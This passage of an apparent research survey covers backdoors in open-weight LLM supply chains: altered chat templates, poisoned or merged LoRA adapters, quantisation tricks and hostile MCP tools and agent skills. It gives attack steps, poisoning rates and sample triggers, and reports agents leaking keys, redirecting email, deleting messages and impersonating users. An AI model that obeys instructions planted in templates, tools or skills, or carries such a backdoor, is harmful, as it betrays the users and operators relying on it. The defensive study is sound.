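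The results varied by model and dataset. With the word as trigger, Llama 3.1 70B chose the attacker's category for 99.6% of film reviews but only 35.6% of Amazon product reviews. Because some test texts already belonged to that category, a model that ignored the instruction would still score about 50% with two categories and 17% with the six Amazon categories. Mistral Small scored 16.6% on the Amazon reviews, so the attack had no visible effect there.

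Wang and colleagues also report rates between 91% and 100% for three commercial models, including GPT-4o mini. Outsiders can't alter those models' templates, so the researchers typed the instruction into the system message themselves. This is evidence that capable models obey such instructions, but it doesn't show that an attacker could insert such an instruction into a commercial service.

An instruction that is always present can also interfere with ordinary use. Without any trigger, Mistral Small's accuracy at recognising spam fell from 77.3% to 51.8%, close to chance. Fogel and colleagues' design avoids this because the template adds nothing until the trigger appears.

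*BadTemplate* supports Wang and colleagues' explanation of why the attack works. When they moved the instruction from the system message to the user's message, the attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 70B fell on all five sets of texts.

### Comparing a template with the original

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and then removed them. The site's security scans raised no warning. The researchers had told Hugging Face about the problem in June 2025. The company replied that it was a matter of how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability, and that it would consider the issue in future designs. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

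A user can do that review by comparing the template in the downloaded file with the one the original developer published. Both are ordinary text, and Fogel and colleagues have released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and shows every line that differs. The developer in the running example could compare them in minutes, provided she gets the original from the repository of the company that trained the model, since another volunteer's copy might have the same backdoor. A merged model may have no single original to compare it with.

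Users need to check the chat template in the specific file they will run. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face's page showed the template from only the first GGUF file in a repository. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and an altered one in the 4-bit version that most laptop users would choose.

If the templates differ, someone has to decide whether the difference is harmful, because volunteers also repair faulty templates and companies add their own system messages or safety rules. Fogel and colleagues concede that treating every difference as suspicious would raise too many false alarms to be practical at scale.

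A large comparison in Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* supports this. Hodgkinson collected the settings of about 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026, downloading only the first 20 MB or so of each file. He looked for mismatches between the template a repository displayed and the one inside the file. The mismatches generally had ordinary explanations, such as adaptation to different software, and he found no malicious template. However, his method could have missed a rare backdoor, because he narrowed the material down to roughly 50 templates worth inspecting, while Fogel's 2026 post counts around 2,600 distinct ones on the hub that month.

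*Canary*, an anonymous and unverified audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, claims to have found four templates with hidden behavioural instructions. The one it quotes comes from a repository with "test" in its name, so it may be somebody's experiment. Attackers did use altered templates in November 2026 (see "Reports of actual attacks"). According to 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, they published clean files first and changed the templates in a later update. A user therefore has to repeat the comparison whenever she downloads a new version.

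She could avoid judging the differences by loading the original company's template instead of the file's. The server program in llama.cpp accepts a template from a separate file, and the researchers used this option to load their altered template in the shopping test. The developer would lose any repairs the volunteer had made, so the model might work less well.

### Automatic checks and protective templates

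Hubs could search templates automatically. Fogel and colleagues propose looking for templates that combine a loop over the messages, a test for particular words in the user's text, and an added system instruction that depends on that test. They consider this combination suspicious, especially with commanding language or a web address, although each element is normal by itself. They believe such a scanner would have caught the altered files in both agent demonstrations, but acknowledge that an attacker who expected it could disguise the pattern. The design in *BadTemplate* doesn't fit the pattern because the template itself contains no such test. Reviewers therefore have to read the text that a template adds as well as its logic.

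Wang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could detect malicious chat templates by reading them. They gave it 40 altered templates, five times each, and it identified them as malicious in only 15 of the 200 attempts. It raised no false alarms on clean templates. It may have missed so many because an instruction to put certain texts in a certain category looks much like a legitimate task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better.

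A model's operator can also use the priority that makes templates useful to attackers. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that remove role markers from the user's messages and label the remaining text as untrusted. Removing the markers keeps users from passing off their own text as system instructions. They tested the templates on seven models with 100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. On average, the models refused 61% of the jailbreaks without any protection, 69% with the template, and 73% with the template and a safety-oriented system message.

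The gains varied between models. The template alone did not help Mistral, and Llama refused fewer jailbreaks with both protections than with either one alone. The models refused almost none of the 100 harmless prompts, but those were simple factual questions, which even a cautious model is unlikely to refuse. Such a template protects the operator against hostile users, but not against a malicious redistributor, who can replace it along with the rest of the file.

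## Experiments with altered weights, adapters and merged models

A user can check a chat template for alterations by reading it line by line, but can't check a model's billions of weights this way. To find a backdoor in weights, a tester has to measure how the model behaves or look for statistical traces of the training that created the backdoor.

### Why a small adapter can carry a backdoor

A LoRA adapter adds a correction, *BA*, to a model's weight matrix *W*. At rank 16, *B* has only 16 columns and *A* only 16 rows, so the files are small even though a contributor usually adapts several matrices in every layer. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of a Llama-2-7B adapter as about 10 MB, compared with 14 GB for the model.

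The rank limits how many patterns the correction can respond to, but not how strongly it responds. For an input *x*, the adapted matrix computes *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*). The 16 numbers in *Ax* measure how closely *x* matches each row of *A*, and *B* turns them into a change in the output. In the simplest case, a backdoor needs only one of these numbers, though real backdoors are usually spread over many matrices. If a row of *A* matches the trigger and little else, its number stays near zero on ordinary text and the output barely changes. When the trigger appears, the number becomes large and *B* shifts the output in the direction the attacker chose.

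Users are unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger by guessing. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) mostly studies a small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and pieces of words), which allows about 119 trillion three-token triggers. Most users also try an adapter only on its advertised task, where a well-made backdoor leaves the results unchanged.

### Poisoning an adapter's training data

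Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how much training data an attacker has to poison. The adapters classified prompts as "injection" (attempts to hijack a model) or "benign", as a developer might do to protect an application. Lelle put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites an internet standards document, in front of some injection prompts, labelled them benign, and added them to 546 clean examples. Lelle then tested whether adding the phrase to 60 other injection prompts would make the adapters classify them as benign.

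| Poisoned examples | Attack success, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Attack success, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0%* | 25.6% |
| 10 | 1.7%* | 85.0% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 96.1% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 100%* |
| 25 | 100%* | 100%* |

The figures are means of three training runs, except those marked with an asterisk, which come from one run. Twenty-five poisoned examples make up 4.4% of the enlarged training set. (Lelle gives 4.2%, which fits 23 examples.) For the larger model, 15 examples, or 2.7%, were enough. However, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of attack on the same set of models and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size, so larger models may not always be easier to poison.

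Success rates varied widely between runs with the same number of poisoned examples. With five examples, the three runs on the 7B model had success rates from 3% to 58%. Each run used different poisoned examples, starting values for the adapter and training order. On a third model, Llama 3.2 1B, 25 examples produced two effective backdoors and one that worked less than a third of the time. This variation offers little protection, because an attacker can train several adapters and publish the best one.

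The adapters remained good at their advertised task. Clean accuracy on the 1.5B model was between 94.5% and 97.4% with any number of poisoned examples, compared with 95.7% for an adapter trained without any. Rank affected the backdoor more than the task. With 25 poisoned examples, the mean attack success rate was 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy was about the same at all three ranks.

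### Triggers that fire on other phrases

An attacker chooses the training phrase but can't fully control what the model learns from it. Lelle tried 42 prefixes on the Qwen 1.5B adapters. With 50 poisoned examples, references to other RFCs worked 96% of the time, and RFC references without a section number 90%. References to other standards, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", worked only 17% of the time. The model had learned to react to "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general, which Lelle calls token-level generalisation.

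Llama 3.2 1B learned a different trigger from the same examples. Its two effective backdoors reacted to the opening "per", so the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" set them off 85% to 90% of the time, while the original trigger in capital letters did so only 5% to 8% of the time. Lelle also trained Qwen adapters with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X". These had a mean success rate of 79% and reacted only to that phrase and close variants of it.

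Lelle can't yet explain why a model settles on one part of a trigger. A broad trigger is convenient for attackers but also risky, because users may set it off by accident. It also means that defenders can reveal a backdoor with a test phrase that doesn't match the trigger exactly, though a phrase that works on one model may fail on another.

### Probing behaviour and measuring weights

Lelle's behavioural test relies on this generalisation. It adds each of a set of test phrases to the start of known injection prompts and records how often the phrase gets them labelled benign. The score is the success rate of the most effective phrase minus the average for all phrases. On a clean adapter, no phrase has much effect, so the score is close to zero. On one strongly backdoored adapter, the most effective phrase worked every time and the average was 30%, giving a score of 0.70.

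Lelle's other test works without running the model. It calculates the size of the correction *BA* for each of the 196 adapted matrices, adjusts for the matrix's dimensions, and measures how much these sizes vary across the adapter. This takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. Poisoning made the sizes vary slightly more on the 1.5B model.

| Test | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged |
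|---|---|---|
| Probing, some phrases mention RFCs, Qwen 1.5B | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Probing, no phrase mentions RFCs, Qwen 1.5B | 25 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Probing, same threshold, Qwen 7B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| Probing, same threshold, Llama 1B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Weight measurement, Qwen 1.5B | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Best of 19 weight measurements, Qwen 7B | 9 of 19 | 0 of 4 |
| Weight measurement, rank-16 threshold used at rank 32 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

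The rows with four clean adapters don't give a real false-alarm rate, because Lelle set each threshold just high enough to clear those same four adapters, which guaranteed a rate of zero. The probing results on Qwen 7B and Llama are a fairer test because the threshold came from another model, but they include only two clean adapters. In the experiment with the "system override" trigger, one clean adapter scored 0.031, above the original threshold of 0.025, so the test would have wrongly flagged it.

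That experiment also tested the case where the user has no idea what the trigger looks like. With every related phrase removed from the test, the three backdoored adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and the clean one scored 0.029, so the score couldn't separate them. Lelle could flag two of the three backdoored adapters by using the average success rate of all phrases instead.

Weight measurement avoids guessing phrases, but it requires clean adapters of the same rank, trained on the same base model, for comparison. Even these were not enough on Qwen 7B, where an adapter's random starting values changed the measurement more than the poisoning did. Lelle considers probing the more portable method.

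A filter is also easier to probe than a general assistant, because it gives one of two answers and the tester knows which one is wrong. The developer in the running example has an adapter that writes code, so she would have to decide what misbehaviour to look for in every answer.

### Merging a backdoor into a useful adapter

An attacker can add a backdoor to an existing adapter instead of building a useful one from scratch. In 2024, Liu and colleagues trained backdoors into adapters for coding and mathematics, using poisoned examples equal to only 1% or 2% of the original training data. A coding adapter then mentioned Amazon in 85% of its answers to questions about OpenAI. It scored 19.4% on a programming test, almost the same as the clean adapter's 19.8%.

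The paper's later title, *LoRATK: LoRA Once, Backdoor Everywhere*, describes an approach that takes less computation, in which the attacker trains one backdoor adapter and merges it into many useful ones. If *B*₁*A*₁ is the useful correction and *B*₂*A*₂ the backdoor, the attacker publishes *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ as a single adapter. Merging requires no further training, but the two corrections may interfere with each other.

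Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, tested this kind of addition on four published adapters. It succeeded on only 21% to 64% of prompts containing the trigger. Their own attack was more reliable and didn't require the original training data:

1. A language model writes inputs suited to the adapter's task, and the adapter answers them. This produces a substitute training set.
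2. The attacker adds poisoned examples and trains a second adapter with a strong backdoor.
3. The attacker measures how much each internal component of the original adapter affects its normal work.
4. The merge keeps more of the original adapter in the components that matter most to the task, and puts more of the backdoor in the others.

The table gives results for six adapters. The false trigger rate is the share of trigger-free inputs that produce the attacker's behaviour. The last two columns cover LLMScan, a detector that runs a model and examines its internal calculations.

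| Adapter and task | Attack success | False trigger rate | Backdoored adapters detected | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLLM, judging whether text is safe | 82.4% | 6.8% | 71.9% | 6.9% |
| AlpacaLlama, general chat | 78.2% | 34.5% | 21.6% | 4.3% |
| PII-Masker, hiding personal details | 76.6% | 18.2% | 89.2% | 14.0% |
| ChatDoctor, medical questions | 67.1% | 33.8% | 25.5% | 1.4% |
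| RussianPanorama, satirical news | 94.0% | 13.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Text2SQL, database queries | 94.5% | 25.8% | not reported | not reported |

Chen and colleagues describe the attack as highly stealthy, which is true compared with earlier methods. Retraining AlpacaLlama directly on poisoned data, for example, gave a false trigger rate of 78%. But a backdoor that activates on a third of trigger-free test inputs could still attract attention. The careful merge was also only moderately better than a simple one. Ordinary weighted averaging, with a high weight on the backdoor, gave an attack success rate of 83.1% and a false trigger rate of 9.5% on SafetyLLM.

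Two other detectors did much worse than LLMScan. PEFTGuard, which inspects an adapter's weights without running the model, flagged no adapters, backdoored or clean. ONION, which looks for words that make an input read unnaturally, detected at most 5.3% of inputs containing the trigger. Two of the triggers were topics, Joe Biden and basketball players, and a sentence about either reads normally.

LLMScan's figures may be optimistic. In a separate comparison in the paper, its overall accuracy against the careful merge is 71%, 59%, 79% and 49% for the first four adapters, and 49% is about what guessing would achieve. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored adapters, the table's figures would imply accuracies of about 83%, 59%, 88% and 62%. Only the AlpacaLlama result is the same in both, and the other three are lower in the separate comparison.

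Honest contributors may also include a backdoored adapter in a simple merge without knowing it. Merging can weaken a backdoor without removing it. When adapters were averaged with a medium weight on the backdoored one, attack success rates were still between 39% and 57% across the first four adapters.

### Accidental damage from fine-tuning and merging

Training on harmless data can change a model in ways the contributor didn't intend. Li and colleagues found that entirely benign examples could weaken the safety behaviour of models trained to follow instructions. They call any shift in safety behaviour "safety alignment drift", whether the model starts to answer harmful requests or to refuse harmless ones.

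Huo, Jiang and colleagues offer a possible explanation in *LoRA-Patch* (2026). They recorded a model's internal activity at each layer on harmful and harmless prompts, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting list of numbers is called the refusal direction, and earlier research had linked it to a model's decision to refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a clean adapter for an ordinary task shifted this direction moderately, and five backdoored adapters shifted it further. The clean adapter's shift shows that training for an unrelated task can affect the internal activity associated with refusing, though it doesn't prove that the model answered more harmful requests.

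Further training, even on clean data, can also make a model worse at its task. Huo and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from adapters for school mathematics by training them further on clean data. Average accuracy fell from 72.3% to 69.4% on Llama 3 8B and by about one percentage point on each of two other models, while the attack success rate hardly changed. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, clean retraining on machine-written examples reduced AlpacaLlama's text-quality score from 0.83 to 0.76 but raised SafetyLLM's accuracy from 93.1% to 95.8%.

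Merging two models by averaging their weights halves any change that fine-tuning made to only one of them. If both started from the same weights *W*, and fine-tuning changed them by *D*₁ and *D*₂, their average is *W* + ½*D*₁ + ½*D*₂. If one contributor trained a model to refuse certain requests and the other did not, the merged model gets only half of the weight change from that training. It may or may not still refuse, because a model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights. Testing the two parent models separately therefore doesn't show whether the merged model will refuse.

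### Changes that appear after quantisation or further training

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest of a small number of permitted values. Suppose these values are 0.01 apart. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.031 to 0.033, the quantised copy stores 0.03 both before and after, so the change is lost. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.034 to 0.036, the stored value goes from 0.03 to 0.04, which is five times the original change. Over billions of weights, many of these errors cancel out, but some small improvements or safety corrections may be lost.

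The developer in the running example has another problem, because her adapter's creator trained *BA* as a correction to the full-precision weights *W*, and she applies it to the quantised weights *Q*(*W*). Her assistant therefore uses *Q*(*W*) + *BA*, which differs from the model the creator tested by the whole rounding error, *Q*(*W*) − *W*.

An attacker could exploit the rounding in quantisation to hide a backdoor. Every weight from just above 0.025 to just below 0.035 becomes 0.03, so the attacker can adjust full-precision weights within that range without changing the quantised copy. The attacker could then publish a model that passes tests at full precision but misbehaves once someone else quantises it. The person who quantises it would spread the backdoor without having added anything. Testing the exact quantised file can catch misbehaviour that appears only after quantisation, but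 the tester still has to find the trigger if there is one.

Further training can activate hidden behaviour as well. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes research by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. Tests of the published weights could then miss the behaviour because it is still dormant. An honest contributor might activate it by training the model on harmless examples, and then publish the result under their own name.

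### Searching for an unknown trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research in February on finding triggers without guessing them, and described it as groundwork for a practical scanner. The method relies on the tendency of models to memorise some of their training data. It gets the model to generate text freely, looks for strings that keep recurring, and checks whether any of them changes the model's output and internal attention as a trigger would. Khilar reports that the method tries 510 different settings for generating text.

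The scanner detected backdoors that trigger a fixed output in 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In a harder test, where the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models tested.

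Zero false alarms among only 13 clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 25%. Even a 1% rate would matter to a hub. If a hub scanned 100,000 models, 100 of which had backdoors, a scanner with the same 88% detection rate would find 88 of those and wrongly flag 999 clean models, so fewer than one in ten flagged models would have a backdoor.

The method also depends on the trigger appearing in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The test covered the sampling step, not Microsoft's complete scanner, but it suggests that topic triggers are harder to recover than fixed phrases.

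Some backdoor triggers have more than one part. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes tests on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Some of the backdoors needed one phrase in the system message and another in the user's message. A search that tries phrases one at a time could try both without triggering the backdoor.

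*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) searches for the trigger phrase that makes the model's output most harmful. It found that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference, which simplifies the search. But the method relies on scoring harm, so it might miss a backdoor that makes the model recommend one company's product.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

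Khilar's method can identify part of a trigger without running the suspect model. It requires the original base model and about five clean fine-tuned copies of it. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and calculates how strongly the difference in the early layers affects each token in the vocabulary.

Raw scores are almost useless because ordinary fine-tuning affects many of the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual range in the clean copies. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token with the most unusual score was "ledger". The user could then run the model with likely phrases containing that word.

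With the rules fixed in advance, the method's top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. The best version of the related detection test flagged none of six clean models. These experiments used fully fine-tuned models with well under a billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the adapter in the running example.

Khilar also designed attacks against the method. In one, training penalised the traces that the method detects. The method then failed on all eight models, while the backdoors still worked every time and clean accuracy did not fall. A detector that works against attackers who don't know about it can therefore fail against those who do.

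Some backdoors may also be impossible to find by any practical inspection of weights. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that such backdoors can exist in certain types of neural network. The proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, whereas the attacks in these experiments rely on ordinary training, which seems to leave more evidence.

### Repairing an adapter

Detecting a backdoor doesn't necessarily show how to remove it. When Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when the input contained a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch. Other features, which carried information between layers, could suppress the switch.

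Removing part of an adapter can weaken a backdoor. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. When Liu and colleagues removed the feed-forward corrections from a mathematics adapter, its rate of mentioning Amazon fell from 92.5% to 35%, and its mathematics score did not fall. Lelle also traced the backdoor mainly to feed-forward parts. But three of the adapters that Chen and colleagues attacked had corrections only in the attention part, so they had no feed-forward corrections to remove.

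LoRA-Patch, the defence that Huo and colleagues developed, leaves the adapter's weights unchanged and adjusts the model's activity while it runs. The user needs a trusted copy of the base model, a small amount of data for the adapter's task, and sets of harmful and harmless prompts, but doesn't need to know the trigger. In each of the last eight layers, the patch changes the activity *h* to:

*h* + 1.1*b* + 0.6*o*

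Here *b* is the base model's refusal direction, and *o* is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is at right angles to *b*, both scaled to length one. The patch mainly pushes the model towards refusing as the base model would, with a smaller adjustment for the adapter.

Huo and colleagues tested it against five backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests when the trigger is present. The figures are averages over the five backdoors.

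| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

Three other defences, including further training on clean data, left average attack success rates between 72% and 80%. LoRA-Patch is clearly better, but attacks still succeed 39% to 50% of the time, which is a serious problem. The patch also targets refusals specifically, so it has no obvious way to stop a coding adapter from adding a malicious link, because the model wouldn't normally refuse the request that triggers it. The accuracy figures come from mathematics problems, so they don't show whether the patch makes a model refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

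Creating the patch for Llama 3 8B took about 15 seconds, but it used almost 23 GB of graphics memory. The developer in the running example chose a quantised copy because her laptop couldn't hold the full model, so she would need a larger machine to make the patch.

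## Experiments with malicious and over-privileged plugins

A plugin influences the model through text that the model reads as it works, so the plugin's author doesn't need to change the model's weights or chat template. Researchers have tested how often agents carry out harmful instructions in that text, and how an agent can do damage with a plugin whose author meant no harm.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT plugins

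OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023. That summer, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, examined the 268 plugins available on 6 June and a few later ones. Each plugin had one description for users and another that the model used to decide when to call it, so a developer could give users and the model different information. The researchers noted that a model could cause problems by interpreting its description too broadly or too narrowly.

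The researchers listed ways in which plugins, users and the platform could attack one another, taking many from research on websites, phone apps and internet-connected devices. They then checked each plugin's files against the list. If a plugin looked capable of an attack, they installed it and tried the relevant function in ChatGPT. They found many plugins with potential security, privacy or safety problems, but cautioned that these could come from bugs or poor practice instead of malice. They aimed to identify possible attacks, and measurements of how often attacks succeed came later.

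ChatGPT plugins ran on their developers' servers, and OpenAI reviewed them before publication. It closed the system in April 2024. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, point out that newer kinds of plugin lack both protections. MCP servers may run on the user's own machine, and the major skill marketplaces don't require a security review.

### How a plugin gains influence

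A plugin's text first enters the model's context, all the text the model works from at a given moment. The table shows its path from there to the user's machine.

| Step | What happens | What a malicious author can do |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The agent software puts the plugin's name and description into the context | Add an instruction to the description, which the model reads even if it never uses the plugin |
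| Choice | The model picks a plugin that seems to fit the user's request | Imitate a common tool, or describe the plugin so broadly that the model picks it often |
| Instructions | The model reads the skill's full text, or the result a tool returns, and acts on it | Add a harmful step among useful ones |
| Execution | The agent runs scripts and commands | Hide the harmful step in a script that the agent runs without reading |

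Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, describe three similar openings for attack in a skill: its header, its instructions and its code.

Skills are hard to defend at the third step because they consist entirely of instructions, so a harmful instruction looks like all the others. An instruction to the agent is easier to spot in an email or web page, which is supposed to contain information.

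At the fourth step, the instructions can make the agent run scripts and other tools with its own privileges, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026). The possible damage depends on the agent software. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) on Anthropic's online service but can run with the user's full permissions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code now offers isolation modes that restrict access to files and the network.

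*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the optional list of tools in a skill's header loosens restrictions, although it looks like another restriction. In at least one major agent, the listed tools run without a confirmation prompt, and all the other tools remain available. The skill in the running example has prior approval for every Git command. If its author added an instruction to send the employer's source code to a stranger's server, the agent could do so without asking the developer, because sending code to a server is an ordinary Git operation.

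One plugin can also affect how the model uses another, because their descriptions share the same context. In *SECGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues proposed isolating third-party apps from one another for this kind of reason.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured this effect with 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers. In each of 1,348 test cases, they added a malicious tool to the list of legitimate ones, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded which tools it tried to call. The malicious tool never had to run. An attack succeeded if its description made the model misuse a legitimate tool, in one of three ways:

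| Attack | Example | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated tool | A tool that gives the time requires the model to read the user's private key first | 36.7% |
| Background rule | A "security check" requires the model to read the key before any file operation | 26.7% |
| Changed detail | A rule about "secure routing" replaces the recipient of every email | 46.7% |

The third attack was the most effective, perhaps because the model does almost exactly what the user asked. Users would also find it hard to notice in a confirmation prompt, which would show the expected email tool with one wrong address.

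Across 20 model settings, the attack's average success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3 14B with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never recognised the attack, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, refused in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the malicious text. In 18.9% of failures, however, the model called the malicious tool directly. The researchers count this as a failure because the attack was supposed to work through a legitimate tool. But a real attacker could have put harmful code in the malicious tool, so the success rates somewhat understate the danger.

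### Harmful instructions in skills

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *Skill-Inject*. They inserted harmful instructions into 23 skills and paired them with ordinary user tasks, making 202 combinations.

In 126 of these, the harm depended on context. For example, one presentation skill told the agent to upload a backup of each file it edited to a server, which would be theft if an attacker ran the server but sensible if the user's company did. When given no policy on such actions, agents followed these instructions from 41.0% of the time (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash). It is debatable how many of these cases were security failures, because the agent had no way to know who ran the server.

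The other 76 combinations used instructions that no agent should follow, such as deleting the whole file system or encrypting the user's documents for ransom. The table's last column shows the share of these instructions that worked at least once when the researchers tried each one in five places in the same skill file. This column covers fewer instructions than the middle column, so the two are only roughly comparable.

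| Model | Success in one attempt | Success in at least one of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The position of the instruction mattered considerably, but the user's task mattered very little. An attacker therefore doesn't need to predict what users will ask for.

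Moving the harmful step into a script raised the attack success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% for the context-dependent instructions and from 53.7% to 62.8% for the obviously harmful ones. In many cases, the agent ran the script without checking it. Adding a sentence to the skill's description also raised the success rate for context-dependent instructions, from 46.8% to 64.5% across three models.

### Whether stronger models resist better

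Wang and colleagues concluded from the MCP tests that more capable models are often easier to exploit because they follow instructions better, and Fogel and colleagues suggested the same for chat templates. The clearest evidence from the MCP tests is that turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode raised the average attack success rate across four model sizes from 15% to about 45%. Size had a less regular effect. With reasoning on, the rate was 42% at 8 billion parameters, 27% at 14 billion, 59% at 32 billion and 51% at 235 billion.

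The Skill-Inject results don't show a steady trend either. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted obvious attacks much better than Sonnet 4.5, but Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, resisted them best.

Among newer models, the flagships resist attacks better than smaller models from the same developer. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) tested attacks split across several skills, each of which looks harmless alone. The attacks succeeded 80.6% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 96.7% against GPT-5.4 Mini. They succeeded 76.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.8% against Sonnet 4.6. An open-weight model, Qwen 3 72B, was the most vulnerable of the eight tested. The choice of agent software changed the success rate against any given model by less than six percentage points. The rates are higher than in Skill-Inject, but the attacks are different, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models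 are less secure.

A model's resistance can also depend on what the attacker wants. *Bad Memory* (2026) planted instructions in agents' stored memories, which, like skills, the agent reads in later sessions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus never leaked passwords or keys, while the weaker GPT-5.2 and Haiku sometimes did. But GPT-5.5 recommended the attacker's chosen product in all ten trials, compared with four in ten for GPT-5.2. An attack involving unauthorised tool use also largely failed only on GPT-5.2, which the paper attributes to that model's limited ability to carry out the task.

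The most likely explanation is that capability has two opposing effects. A stronger model is better at recognising theft or destruction, but it is also better at carrying out an instruction it doesn't recognise as harmful. Stronger models also help attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), which used a language model to write and improve attacks, the defending models' resistance fell as the attacking model became stronger, though those attacks weren't specific to plugins.

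### Harm without a malicious author

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *CONTRA*, studied how ordinary settings can lead an agent to misuse a skill. They based their agent on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that keeps its settings in text files. These files cover its personality, its user, its memories and a "heartbeat" list of jobs to do at regular intervals without a new request. The researchers took the 473 most downloaded skills on ClawHub and ran an automated search:

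1. A language model thinks of several harmful actions for each skill, such as deleting large numbers of Slack messages. The researchers left out the least serious, which gave them 1,590 actions.
2. The search starts with a fresh OpenClaw installation and an ordinary task.
3. Other models propose five new configurations, each with a change to one file. They may not request the harmful action or hide instructions in the files.
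4. The agent runs with each configuration, using simulated tools so that nothing real can go wrong. A judge model decides whether the agent carried out the action without proper authorisation.
5. If none succeeds, the search builds on an earlier configuration, usually a promising one. It continues for up to 25 rounds, or 125 configurations.

The search found a configuration that led to a harmful action for 75.1% of the skills, and it succeeded for 39.2% of the individual actions. In the Slack example, two changed files together led the agent to delete messages in bulk. One described "digital hygiene" as part of the agent's role and discouraged it from asking for confirmation, and the other scheduled a regular clean-up. A separate judge rated 91.8% of the successful configurations as benign.

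The 75.1% figure counts a popular skill if at least one configuration leads to at least one of its harmful actions. It doesn't mean that three-quarters of popular skills are dangerous when installed normally, and Pandey and colleagues also distinguish their result from the risk of a default installation. If each configuration independently had a 1% chance of causing a particular action, the chance of at least one success in 125 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁵, or about 72%. The real search was more efficient than random attempts because it built on configurations that had come close.

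Changing a single file was enough for only 8.3% of the actions, and most successes required two or three changes. But in one Slack test, the agent impersonated a user in public channels under its default configuration.

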